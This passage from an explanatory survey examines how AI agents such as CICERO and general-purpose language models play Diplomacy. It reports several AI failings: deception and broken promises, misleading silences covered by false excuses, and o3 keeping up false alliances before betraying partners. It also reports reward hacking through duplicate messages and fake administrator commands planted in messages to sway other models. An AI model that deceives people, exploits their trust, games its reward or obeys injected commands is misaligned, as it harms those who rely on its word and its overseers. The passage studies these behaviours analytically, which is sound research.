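The researchers also ran 280 simulated games for each of several altered versions of CICERO. In each game, one copy of the altered version played against either six imitation agents, which copy human orders and messages, or six ordinary CICEROs. An even share among seven players is 14.3%.

| Single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
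| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sending no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Against imitation agents, CICERO did no better than average when silent but took half the points when talkative. The content of its messages hardly mattered, since removing the intents and filters that keep them consistent with its plan didn't lower its score. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well, so the imitation agents had learned to be friendly to anyone who wrote to them often. Talking more was much less effective at winning over opponents when all six were CICEROs.

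These games can't show whether honesty helps against people, because an imitation agent that responds mainly to the number of messages won't punish a false one. The value function's contribution is clearer. Replacing it with one trained only on human games lowered CICERO's score against both kinds of opponent, so self-play had taught the planner something that human games alone had not about which positions lead to points.

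### How a stab comes about

CICERO can betray an ally without a separate procedure for doing so, because its messages describe its current plan, new messages change that plan, and it plays whichever plan is latest.

Suppose CICERO plays Austria in the earlier example, with an army in Galicia and a Russian army in Warsaw. Supporting the Russian move into Silesia would give CICERO an expected score of 0.19. Attacking Warsaw would give it 0.22 if the Russian army leaves and 0.15 if it stays. At first CICERO thinks Russia is equally likely to leave or stay, which makes the attack worth 0.185. This is less than 0.19, so CICERO plans to support the move and tells Russia so.

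Russia replies that the army will leave for Silesia. CICERO now puts the chance of this at 85%, which raises the value of the attack to about 0.21. The offer was true when CICERO made it, but Russia's trusting reply has made the attack the better option.

The conversation still has some weight in the final choice. CICERO picks the set of orders a that maximizes

u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a),

where u is the expected score and τ is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation. Suppose people in Austria's position would give the support 90% of the time and make this attack 1% of the time. The difference in the second term is then 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. The attack has to gain more than 1.35 percentage points of expected score, and here it gains 1.95, so CICERO attacks.

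In this example, breaking a promise in effect carries a penalty of 1.35 points. If people would make the attack only once in 10,000 times, the penalty would rise to 2.7 points, though the planner might then not evaluate the attack at all, since it keeps only 35 sets of orders per player. A capture on the last turn can easily be worth more than the penalty. In the worked example of sum-of-squares scoring, one more center gave the leader between 5.3 and 7.6 points.

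The planner leaves out some of the downsides of a stab. Its value function takes the board and recent orders as input but no messages, so it may have learned that people retaliate against an attack, but it can't distinguish an attack that broke a promise from one that didn't. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the course of a game. A person deciding whether to betray Russia in 1903 might consider whether Russia would still listen to them in 1906, but CICERO has no step for this.

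CICERO's promises about later turns are based on even less planning, because the planner chooses orders only for the current turn. For later turns, the intent contains orders that a separate network predicts from human games. If CICERO offers to help Italy next year, the offer reflects what a person might plan in that position, but the planner hasn't checked whether helping Italy would benefit CICERO.

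CICERO can also mislead a partner by saying nothing. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO, describes this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Once CICERO had decided to attack, its candidate messages to the victim were honest about the attack. The filter rejected them because sending them would have hurt CICERO's position, so the victim heard nothing. If the two were still working together on the next turn, CICERO would often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and say it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, as long as CICERO didn't use it repeatedly on the same player.

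The filter probably wasn't the only cause of the silence. According to the supplement to the CICERO paper, the program compares eight candidate messages by how they would change the recipient's likely orders. If the differences are large enough, it drops the worst three, which would leave five. The other filters may have removed the rest. A separate network also decides whether to write to a player at all. It was trained on human games, in which people may well go quiet before a stab.

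### "Largely honest and helpful"

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they reached human-level play by controlling CICERO's messages "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, went further in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, saying that the design ruled out intentional backstabbing and that all of CICERO's messages matched its current plans, though "sometimes it changes its mind". The team gave the same account on Reddit in December 2022, posting as MetaAI_Official, and argued that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys trust. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* made a stronger claim, that the creators had intentionally removed CICERO's ability to lie.

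The researchers' own tests don't support so strong a claim. Experts judged 93% of 126 unfiltered messages consistent with CICERO's plan. In a separate sample of 1,013 messages from an early version, 20 contradicted the plan. The filter for contradictions caught 13 of the 20 (65%) but also dropped 24% of the other messages. That leaves 7 contradictory messages out of roughly 760, or about 1%. CICERO sent about 130 messages per league game, so if the final version had the same error rate, about one message per game would have been false when CICERO sent it. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it fits "largely honest" better than Lewis's "all".

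Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reviewed the league transcripts and concluded that CICERO was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require CICERO to have beliefs or intentions of its own.

In Park and colleagues' most serious example, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that it wasn't a change of mind, because CICERO had made its plan with Germany before promising to defend England. CICERO finished the game with more than twice as many centers as the runner-up.

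They give other examples too:

- As France in the same game, CICERO agreed to a demilitarized zone with England and soon afterward proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then stab it.
- After a ten-minute failure of its servers, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

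The North Sea exchange left England with a false belief that helped CICERO, so it is reasonable to call the exchange deceptive. It is harder to establish that it was "premeditated", which suggests that CICERO planned the promise as part of the attack. The planner chooses one turn's orders and doesn't plan a series of conversations. The promise was also conditional on someone else invading. An intent is a list of orders and can't express a condition, so the language model may have based this one on how people talk in such positions. In league games, a different computer handled the conversation with each player, and the transcript doesn't show what plan CICERO had when it wrote to England. CICERO may have changed plans more than once, though that seems a strained explanation for such a neat sequence.

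However, the design does favor some misleading messages. Suppose CICERO plans to attack England. When it writes to England, it suggests whichever plausible set of English orders would be best for CICERO if its own plan goes ahead, and those orders may well leave England undefended. When candidate messages differ enough in their effect, the value filter also drops the ones that would make England's likely reply worse for CICERO. If a false reassurance gets past the contradiction filter, these steps can favor it because England will believe it, so the pursuit of score can shape CICERO's messages even when it hasn't planned to lie.

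The other examples involve less planning. An intent doesn't include reasons, so when CICERO explained its attack on Russia, the language model had no record of the actual calculation and must have produced a plausible excuse. The girlfriend is even easier to explain, because people on webDiplomacy mention their private lives and the model imitated them. Bakhtin and colleagues knew this, since they had blocked about a hundred words and phrases to reduce it. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped CICERO by making it seem human. That is possible, but nothing in the design would have led CICERO to invent a girlfriend for that purpose.

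The two sides partly answer different questions. Meta's researchers asked whether a message matched CICERO's plan when it was sent, and Park and colleagues asked whether people ended up with false beliefs that benefited CICERO. In the Galicia example, Austria's offer would pass the first test but still mislead Russia. Someone who wants to rely on an agent's word has more reason to use the second test, because a promise is of little use if the agent drops it when the next message arrives.

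Later accounts have mostly kept the stronger reading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, repeats the claim that CICERO planned fake alliances. Zijlstra's 2026 recollections are closer to the design. He says CICERO generally didn't lie about what it was doing, which was a strategic choice by its makers, but withheld what would have been damaging to admit.

### Twenty-four games with people who knew

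Park and colleagues chose striking examples and did not estimate how common they were. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often CICERO and people broke their word. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and CICERO playing the remaining powers. The games typically lasted fourteen movement turns, or seven game years. Participants knew that CICERO was playing but not which powers it controlled. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or a lie.

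CICERO won 20 of the games. It filled 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Its lead in supply centers varied widely from power to power.

| Power | CICERO's average centers at the end | People's average | CICERO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 6.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 6.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
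| England | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| France | 7.7 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

Austria and Turkey account for most of the difference, while people playing Italy did almost as well as CICERO. Some averages are based on few games (people played England only five times), but they show how far CICERO could expand, which the league scores don't, and that it expanded well from most starting positions.

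Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this more to tactics than to talking. In 180 further games between seven CICEROs, three could send messages. Some sent ordinary messages, some only messages about specific moves, and some random messages taken from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 centers compared with random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. As in Meta's simulations, what a CICERO wrote made little difference to other CICEROs.

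To find broken promises in the games with people, the researchers used a program that translates messages into orders. The program counted a broken commitment when a player promised a particular order, or agreed to someone else's proposal, and then did something different.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
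| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than CICERO. But sending more harmless messages lowers a player's rate of deception even if the player makes just as many false promises, and CICERO sent about twice as many messages per player as people did. The difference almost disappears when broken commitments are counted per player per game, with about 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for people.

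The counts are also uncertain. When an expert checked a sample, only about half of the cases the program had flagged were real, and it had missed nearly a third of the real ones. The program checks only specific moves, so it can't detect a false offer of alliance. It would probably also have missed CICERO's promise to defend England in the North Sea, because that promise named no order. The low rate suggests that CICERO broke its explicit promises about as often as people do, but it doesn't refute Park and colleagues, because most of their main examples are of a kind the program can't detect.

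People still trusted CICERO less than they trusted each other. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. These judgments were poor evidence of actual lying. People marked 45 of their own messages to each other as deliberate lies, and the recipients recognized only five. Participants also became good at identifying CICERO during a game, so some of their suspicion may have been a reaction to playing against a program.

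People also lied to CICERO more often than to each other, marking 273 of their messages to it (5.3%) as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players did this because they believed CICERO doesn't hold grudges. That belief fits the design, which has no long-term model of relationships. This is a drawback because players have little reason to be honest with an agent that soon forgets a lie.

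CICERO was also less persuasive than people. Both tried to change another player's orders in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people 21.1% of the time, while CICERO succeeded 10.9% of the time. CICERO evidently didn't need to be especially persuasive to gain many supply centers.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model taken from CICERO to help identify proposals that are likely to be deceptive. The same kind of estimate that CICERO uses to judge whether an attack is worthwhile can help a player recognize a suspiciously generous offer.

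### Planned for score, or copied from people

CICERO's planner compares attacking a partner with the alternatives and chooses the attack when the expected gain in score is large enough. Human games influence which attacks it considers and how it expects other players to respond, but CICERO doesn't attack a partner just because people often do so in the same position. It decides on truces the same way, as the three English replies show.

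CICERO mostly imitates human wording. Its greetings, excuses, professions of friendship and promises about later years come from a model that learned how people write in such situations. Its silences and its suggestions to the recipient are partly imitated and partly chosen for score, because human games determine which options are plausible and the search for score selects among them.

A stab that Zijlstra suffered from Diplodocus supports this division, since Diplodocus has no language model. Playing Italy, it moved into one of his Austrian home centers early in the game, then seemed to make amends by building fleets and repeatedly supporting his units when they didn't need it. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, it immediately launched what he calls a crippling attack. An agent can evidently win a partner's trust and exploit it without sending messages, though the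 friendly signals may have been imitation, since Diplodocus too had learned from human games.

Zijlstra also recalls a game in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its whole homeland, and with it any chance of building new units, to move into areas that were easier to defend. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position. An agent that grabbed the nearest center, as GreedyBot does, would not have played this way. The game suggests that Diplodocus's planner treats a particular center partly as a means to a better result.

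That result still depended on how many centers it held at the end, as CICERO's did. The expected gain from a stab includes the points for the captured center, as with DeepMind's Conditional Deviator. CICERO's stabs are therefore good evidence that an agent planning for score will drop a partner when its estimates favor doing so, but much weaker evidence that an agent with a different goal would have had reason to take Warsaw.

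## General-purpose language models playing standard Diplomacy

CICERO's language model wrote its messages, but a separate planner chose its moves. Since 2025, researchers have also tested general-purpose language models that do both. Most of these models had not been trained to play Diplomacy or rewarded for taking centers, though the text they learned from probably included rulebooks and strategy articles. They got their goal from the prompt, the written instructions a model receives before it acts.

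### Models of 2026 against GPT-5.4

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They stopped each game after at most 20 phases, or roughly four to seven game years, and counted supply centers. Every model, including GPT-5.4 itself, played against GPT-5.4.

| Model | Average centers at the end | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
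| GPT-5.4 | 4.70 | ±0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.16 | ±0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the game | 2.96 | ±0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.72 | ±0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 2.64 | ±0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.46 | ±0.25 |

The seven powers start with an average of 3.14 centers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore finished with about as many centers as it started with, and the models below it finished with fewer. Wu and colleagues write that such models often fell back on defensive, uncooperative play against strong opponents.

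GPT-5.4's average of 4.70 centers in games against copies of itself is weak evidence of its strength. Seven players sharing 34 centers can average at most 4.86, so the figure shows only that the seven copies together took nearly all the neutral centers. The low center counts of other models when they played against GPT-5.4 are better evidence.

### The board as text

Most of the evidence on how untrained models behave comes from Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. They built a harness, a program that connects any language model to the game, and tested it with models available in mid-2025. A turn works like this:

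1. **Describe the position.** The program turns the board into text. For each unit, it lists the neighboring provinces, the nearest foreign units, and the nearest centers the player doesn't own, with a route to each.
2. **Negotiate.** The models exchange private or public messages, in three rounds per turn in the main tests.
3. **Take notes.** Each model summarizes the talks, updates its goals, and rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.
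4. **Write orders.** The model receives a list of legal orders and explains its reasoning before choosing. If it answers too late or gives an invalid order, the program tries again and then makes the unit hold.

The standard prompt defines the goal as world domination through control of 18 supply centers. It also includes the tips "Expand aggressively" and "Avoid passive hold moves", so a model that takes a center is following advice as well as pursuing the goal.

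Duffy and colleagues measure performance with a game score:

Game score = Y_alive + C + W × (Y_max − Y_win).

Y_alive is the year the player was eliminated, or the final year if it survived. C is its number of supply centers, and W is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The published scores are consistent with counting years from 1900. In a game that ends in 1925, a survivor with 10 centers would score 25 + 10 = 35, and a player eliminated in 1910 would score 10. A player who won in 1915 with 18 centers would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

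Under this formula, one more center adds a point to the researchers' score, the same as one more year of survival. But the prompt for writing orders gives the models a different goal. They must control 18 centers, and no other result is acceptable. This is closer to solo scoring, so a tenth center matters to the model's goal only as a step toward 18.

Each model in the benchmark played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Moonshot's Kimi-K2 at 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 39.5. The margins of error were about three points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Mistral-Small scored 31.1, which corresponds to about six centers if it survived every game. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders.

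### Why the models held still

In early tests many models, especially small ones, ordered more than half their units to hold. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times to make play more aggressive, and measured the effect on Mistral-Small.

| Prompt | What changed | Orders to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Told the model to support its own attacks first and allies' moves second | 45.8% |
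| Version 2 | Added that nearly every hold wastes a turn and that even failed moves tie down enemies | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Added that holding never wins, demanded a list of centers to capture, and gave more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

In version 3 of the prompt, the list of centers to capture had to include at least one. Devstral-Small, playing France with this prompt, took nearly twice as many centers as with the baseline and won 9 of 10 games instead of 3. Ten games is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

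The models may have been passive at first because they didn't know how to expand, or because they knew how but weren't inclined to. Several details suggest weak skill. The program turns failed orders into holds, so some holds may have been attempted moves. Stronger models held less often. If the baseline runs used the standard prompt, the models had already read instructions to expand and avoid holding.

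Another experiment, in which Devstral-Small replayed a single turn many times, supports the same conclusion. More of its orders succeeded when the researchers repeated the list of legal moves in a shorter form, explained support orders with examples, or left out the orders from earlier turns. They tried the last change because earlier orders tended to influence the models. A model may therefore hold partly because it held last turn, not only because of a strategy or a preference for peace.

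Lack of skill can't explain all of Mistral-Small's holds. Version 2 mainly added arguments against holding, and the share of holds fell by five points, so the model must already have been able to write at least some of the moves that replaced them. Version 3 had the largest effect, but it combined stronger language with more instruction, so the researchers can't tell how much each contributed. Testing the examples without the exhortations, and the exhortations without the examples, would separate the two effects.

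An account on ElevenReader of the project's exhibition games reports that Claude models persistently preferred peace, even when this meant certain defeat, while o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners. The Claude models' behavior suggests a lack of interest in winning, but a model may also choose peace because it fails to recognize that it is losing. The account gives no counts of either behavior.

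These experiments provide little evidence about whether agents with different goals would seek territory. The baseline models had a goal that required 18 centers and often failed to pursue it effectively. With version 3, they had to name centers to capture, so capturing was part of the task. A better test would use a capable model, give it no advice about expansion, and change its goal, as researchers have done in Welfare Diplomacy.

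### Friendship and growing armies

o3 and Kimi-K2 had similar scores in the benchmark, but the other players rated o3 much more favorably, even when its army was large. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from allies. They ran the benchmark again without messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points (p = 0.79) to 3.1 points (p = 0.021).

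This fits the idea but is weak evidence for it. The second lead is statistically significant and the first isn't, but that doesn't show that the lead changed. A rough calculation from the p-values gives the 2.45-point change a margin of error of more than five points. Even if the change is real, Kimi-K2 may have lost more from silence than o3 gained, since Kimi-K2 often used threats to extract concessions. Counting how often o3 passed up an ally's undefended center would test the explanation more directly.

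Goodwill generally falls as a player's army grows, as one would expect in a game where people unite against the leader. In these games, however, models that owned many centers increasingly rated everyone else as an enemy, while the others' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, name Claude Opus 4 as the exception to the fall in growing players' ratings of others.

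A leader that needs its neighbors' centers to reach 18 has good reason to see them as opponents. The other players' slower response is more surprising and may have made it easier for the leader to win. Most of the opponents were small models, so stronger ones might form a coalition sooner.

The small models were also easy to sway. In one experiment, six copies of Mistral-Small regarded Turkey as an enemy, and another model (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1-mini) played Turkey and had one round of talks to win them over by a prescribed method. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness rarely worked. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts, and fake administrator commands inside messages succeeded in 31%. An attempt counted as a success if a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. The experiment ended too early to show whether that power also stopped attacking.

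### Broken promises

The language models broke many promises without being programmed to, whereas DeepMind's researchers had to program their agents to break agreements. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in the messages of four models, each playing France in eight games, and to judge whether each model's next orders kept them.

| Model | Defense promises broken | Neutrality promises broken | Joint attack promises broken | Support promises broken |
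|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises (35.2%) and Kimi-K2 the most (51.2%). Duffy and colleagues think the models understood the strategic downside of keeping a promise, because they kept promises with little downside and broke those that restricted them.

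Incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, which these models often did, but keeping a promise of support requires a valid order that matches another player's move. The standard prompt lists the available supports for a player's own units, but the model must work out how to support other powers' units. The judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Some of the broken support promises were therefore probably mistakes rather than betrayals.

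Kimi-K2 broke almost half of its defense promises. This is harder to excuse because many of them were non-aggression pacts, which a player can keep by not attacking. The exact rates are uncertain, since repeated judgments of the same messages agreed only moderately. They also can't be compared with the 0.8% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found for CICERO, which was a share of all messages, not of promises.

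One of Kimi-K2's games contains a clear stab. In fall 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to withdraw two armies or face war. Italy complied, but France invaded in spring 1908. Kimi-K2 wrote in its private diary that moving from Tuscany to Rome "disrupts Italy's southern holdings and prepares for further expansion."

In its diary, the model describes capturing Rome, a supply center, as a way to weaken a rival and expand further. Earlier agents gave no reasons, so this is a new kind of evidence that a player values a center as a means to other goals. The evidence is limited because the model's stated reason may not have determined its order, and the prompt had recommended expansion.

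In another game Kimi-K2 played Turkey and was far more submissive. When o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, Kimi-K2 gave it up, although it could have defended itself. Russia then went after Ankara too, and Turkey lost its last center in fall 1905. Kimi-K2 also shared intelligence with Russia. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 adapts to the strength of its opponent. But it was dominant as France in the first game and threatened as Turkey in the second, so its position may explain the difference just as well.

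### How people and models negotiate

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to identify eight negotiation tactics in messages from about 4,000 human games on webDiplomacy. They then compared each player's tactics with the supply centers that player gained or lost that year.

| Tactic | Correlation with yearly center gain |
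|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 |
| Sharing information about others | 0.18 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 |
| Apologizing | 0.18 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 |

All eight correlations are positive but weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in center gains. Players who wrote more also used more of every tactic. Li and colleagues made some adjustments for length, but the direction of cause remains unclear. Discussing moves may help a player gain centers, but a player who is gaining centers also has more units to discuss and more neighbors who want to talk.

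The researchers then gave three models 1,000 situations from these games and asked them to reply to the other player's last message. The models were Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Magistral used the tactics in the most human-like proportions. The Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 was the least human-like, especially in discussing moves and sharing information. All three differed from people in how they reassured others and shared personal thoughts.

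Further training on 18,420 human messages, taken from phases in which the player gained centers, made all three models more human-like. Li and colleagues didn't have the retrained models play the game, so it is unknown whether the training would help them gain allies or territory.

### Language models trained on the game

Some researchers have trained language models directly for Diplomacy, which again raises the problem of how to reward centers. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes training Qwen3-235B in games with full negotiation. The model received +1 for each center it gained and −1 for each it lost, much like DipNet, and a further 0.2 for each center above its starting number. It also earned 0.02 for every message during movement phases, so 50 messages earned as much as the +1 for gaining a center.

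The model learned to send duplicate messages, which earned reward without helping it negotiate. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing, so the habit had evidently spread from the rewarded action to a similar one. An agent may therefore take an unrewarded action, such as building units, without having learned what the action is good for.

To see what else changed during Qwen3's training, the researchers ran the transcripts through a second language model and looked for patterns in its internal activity that became more or less common. Qwen3 increasingly wrote like Napoleon or an emperor and used royal titles. Its tendency to divide the map into "your area" and "my area" also changed measurably.

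Another hypothesis, generated by a model that summarized the transcripts, was that training changed how often Qwen3 proposed pacts to powers it secretly planned to attack. Giving other models this hypothesis did not significantly help them tell early transcripts from late ones. But the test used short excerpts, and a betrayal may only be visible across several turns, so the effect of training on honesty remains unclear.

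The researchers also added ten of the behaviors they had found to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.2 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006 with ten games in each group, but that value fits twenty games per group better. If the published margins are standard deviations, ten games per group would give a p-value just above 0.05.

A second training run with the same reward failed to improve because the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase. Wu and colleagues also found that rewarding centers doesn't guarantee expansion. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 60 games played by GPT-5.4, then had it practice with a reward based on how many centers it held. The model also built a library of short written plans to reuse. It still finished games against GPT-5.4 with slightly fewer centers than the average power starts with.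 In both cases, the model's skill limited how many centers it could take, even though it was rewarded for taking more.

DipLLM, the fine-tuned model that Xu and colleagues tested in no-press games, is the strongest example of training overcoming this limit. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. A player with many units can have more than 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of orders, but each unit has only about 26 options, so DipLLM chooses orders one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account.

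DipNet played games to create the training data, and a piKL search estimated the expected score of possible orders. DipLLM learned to approximate the policy that this search produces, so its expansion, like CICERO's, came from human habits and a search for score.

DipLLM averaged 23.0% under sum-of-squares scoring and CICERO's planner 20.8% in the group of five agents where DipNet averaged 1.8%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as CICERO. CICERO played these games without the search it normally uses to choose orders. In a separate test with search turned on, one DipLLM still won more than an even share of games against six copies of CICERO. Neither agent could send messages, so the results don't show which would negotiate better.

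Xu and colleagues also tested how much each part of their method contributed, by playing one agent against six DipNets.

| Version of the language model | Average score | Games in which it lost all its centers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all orders at once | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Fine-tuned, all orders at once | 0.8% | 80.8% |
| Untrained, one unit at a time | 9.9% | 53.3% |
| Fine-tuned, one unit at a time | 29.4% | 29.0% |

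Asking the untrained model for one order at a time raised its score from almost nothing to 9.9%, without changing its goal or rewarding it for territory. This is further evidence that an untrained model's failure to take centers can come from difficulty turning a plan into orders. The model still scored below an even share of 14.3% until it was trained on Diplomacy games.

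## Welfare Diplomacy: what happens when armies cost points

In standard Diplomacy, players rarely have to choose between points and units. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) changed the rules to force this choice and had language models play both versions.

### Centers minus units

Movement, support and capture work as before. After each winter, every player receives welfare points equal to the centers they own minus their units on the board. The points add up from year to year, and nobody can take them away. The game ends after a fixed number of years (ten in most of the experiments), even if a player owns 18 centers sooner. Nobody wins outright, so each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Players can disband units in any winter to earn more points, even if they have enough centers to support them.

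A player with six centers and six units earns no points that year. With two units the player earns four points, and with no units, six points. Each unit reduces the player's yearly points by one, so it is worth having only if it protects or captures enough centers to make up for the lost points.

Welfare Diplomacy separates armies from the score, but supply centers still count directly, because each one adds a point a year unless a unit cancels it.

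The game is also no longer zero-sum. If the seven players own all 34 centers and have no units, they earn 34 points a year between them, and each unit lowers that total by one. Under sum-of-squares or draw-size scoring, players can only divide a fixed number of points.

### When a war pays for itself

Suppose one player keeps six centers and two units throughout the game. Another also starts with six centers but keeps as many units as its centers support for two years, earning nothing, takes four more centers, and then disbands all but two units.

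| Total points after | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful player (4 a year) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Conqueror (0 for two years, then 8 a year) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Conquest breaks even after four years and leads 24 to 20 after five. In a ten-year game it would lead 64 to 40.

More generally, suppose a player gives up s points a year during a war of m years, gains g centers, and afterward has as many units as a peaceful player would. The war raises the player's total score only if the game continues for more than m(1 + s/g) years after the war begins. In the example, this is 2 × (1 + 4/4) = 4 years. If the war had brought only two centers, the threshold would have been six years.

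A long war therefore makes sense only early in the game. A small attack can still be worthwhile in the last fall, because a player who already has a unit next to an empty center can take it and gain a point without giving up any. The example also assumes that nobody fights back and that the conqueror can safely shrink from ten units to two.

### A plan in which everyone disarms

Mukobi and colleagues prove that disarmament can be stable on a simplified board with at least six players, each with one unit in one home center. Every home center connects only to its own neutral center, and all the neutral centers border one another.

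Under the plan, each player takes their own neutral center in the first year, does nothing until the winter of year k, and then disbands all their units. If someone breaks the plan, the others rebuild and take that player's centers. The plan is provably a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by breaking it alone.

A player with two centers earns one point a year while keeping one unit and two points a year after disbanding it. If the player disbands in the winter of year k, the total over a game of T years is 2T − k + 1. In a ten-year game, everyone gets 20 points by disarming in the first winter but only 11 by waiting until the last. Early disarmament is better for all of them, but it leaves more time for someone to cheat.

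Suppose one player keeps their unit when the others disband in the first winter. That player earns one point instead of two. The next year they capture a neighbor's empty center, disband and earn three points instead of two, so their total is the same as if they had disbanded at the start. But the others rebuild that winter. The cheater can collect at most two more points in the rest of the game, while a player who had kept to the plan would collect two every year.

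The proof fails if everyone disarms exactly two years before the end. In a ten-year game, a cheater could keep one unit in the winter of year 8 and build a second, earning no points that year. In year 9 they take two empty centers and earn two points, with four centers and two units. In year 10 they can reach five centers, disband both units and earn five points. They earn seven points over the three years instead of six, and the game ends before anyone can retaliate.

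The threat of punishment is the weak point. Each unit a punisher rebuilds lowers its score by one point per year, so each punisher might prefer to leave the job to the others. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that players may have an incentive to abandon the punishment once they have to carry it out. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents had the same problem. The proof also covers only one cheater at a time, and its extension to the full map is a conjecture.

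Even peaceful players have to decide how to divide the neutral centers. On a second simplified board, two players can both reach a neutral center, and whoever takes it earns twice as much as the other. Either outcome is an equilibrium, so the rules don't determine who gets it. On the real map, Mukobi and colleagues expect similar disputes in the Balkans, where Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey can all reach neutral centers. In these plans, players give up their armies only after the neutral centers have been taken.

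Mukobi and colleagues described the rules on several online Diplomacy forums. The players who replied, none of whom had played the variant, expected human games to be rougher. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would make an early agreement and keep it. They predicted an arms build-up at first, more cooperation in the middle of the game, and heavy disbanding near the end, with late stabs still likely.

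### GPT-4 under both sets of rules

The researchers tested six models, all from 2023 and now outdated: GPT-4 and its base version, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. In the main tests, one model played all seven powers. It received the position as text, wrote private reasoning, then produced orders and messages, with three rounds of messages per turn. They ran five games per condition.

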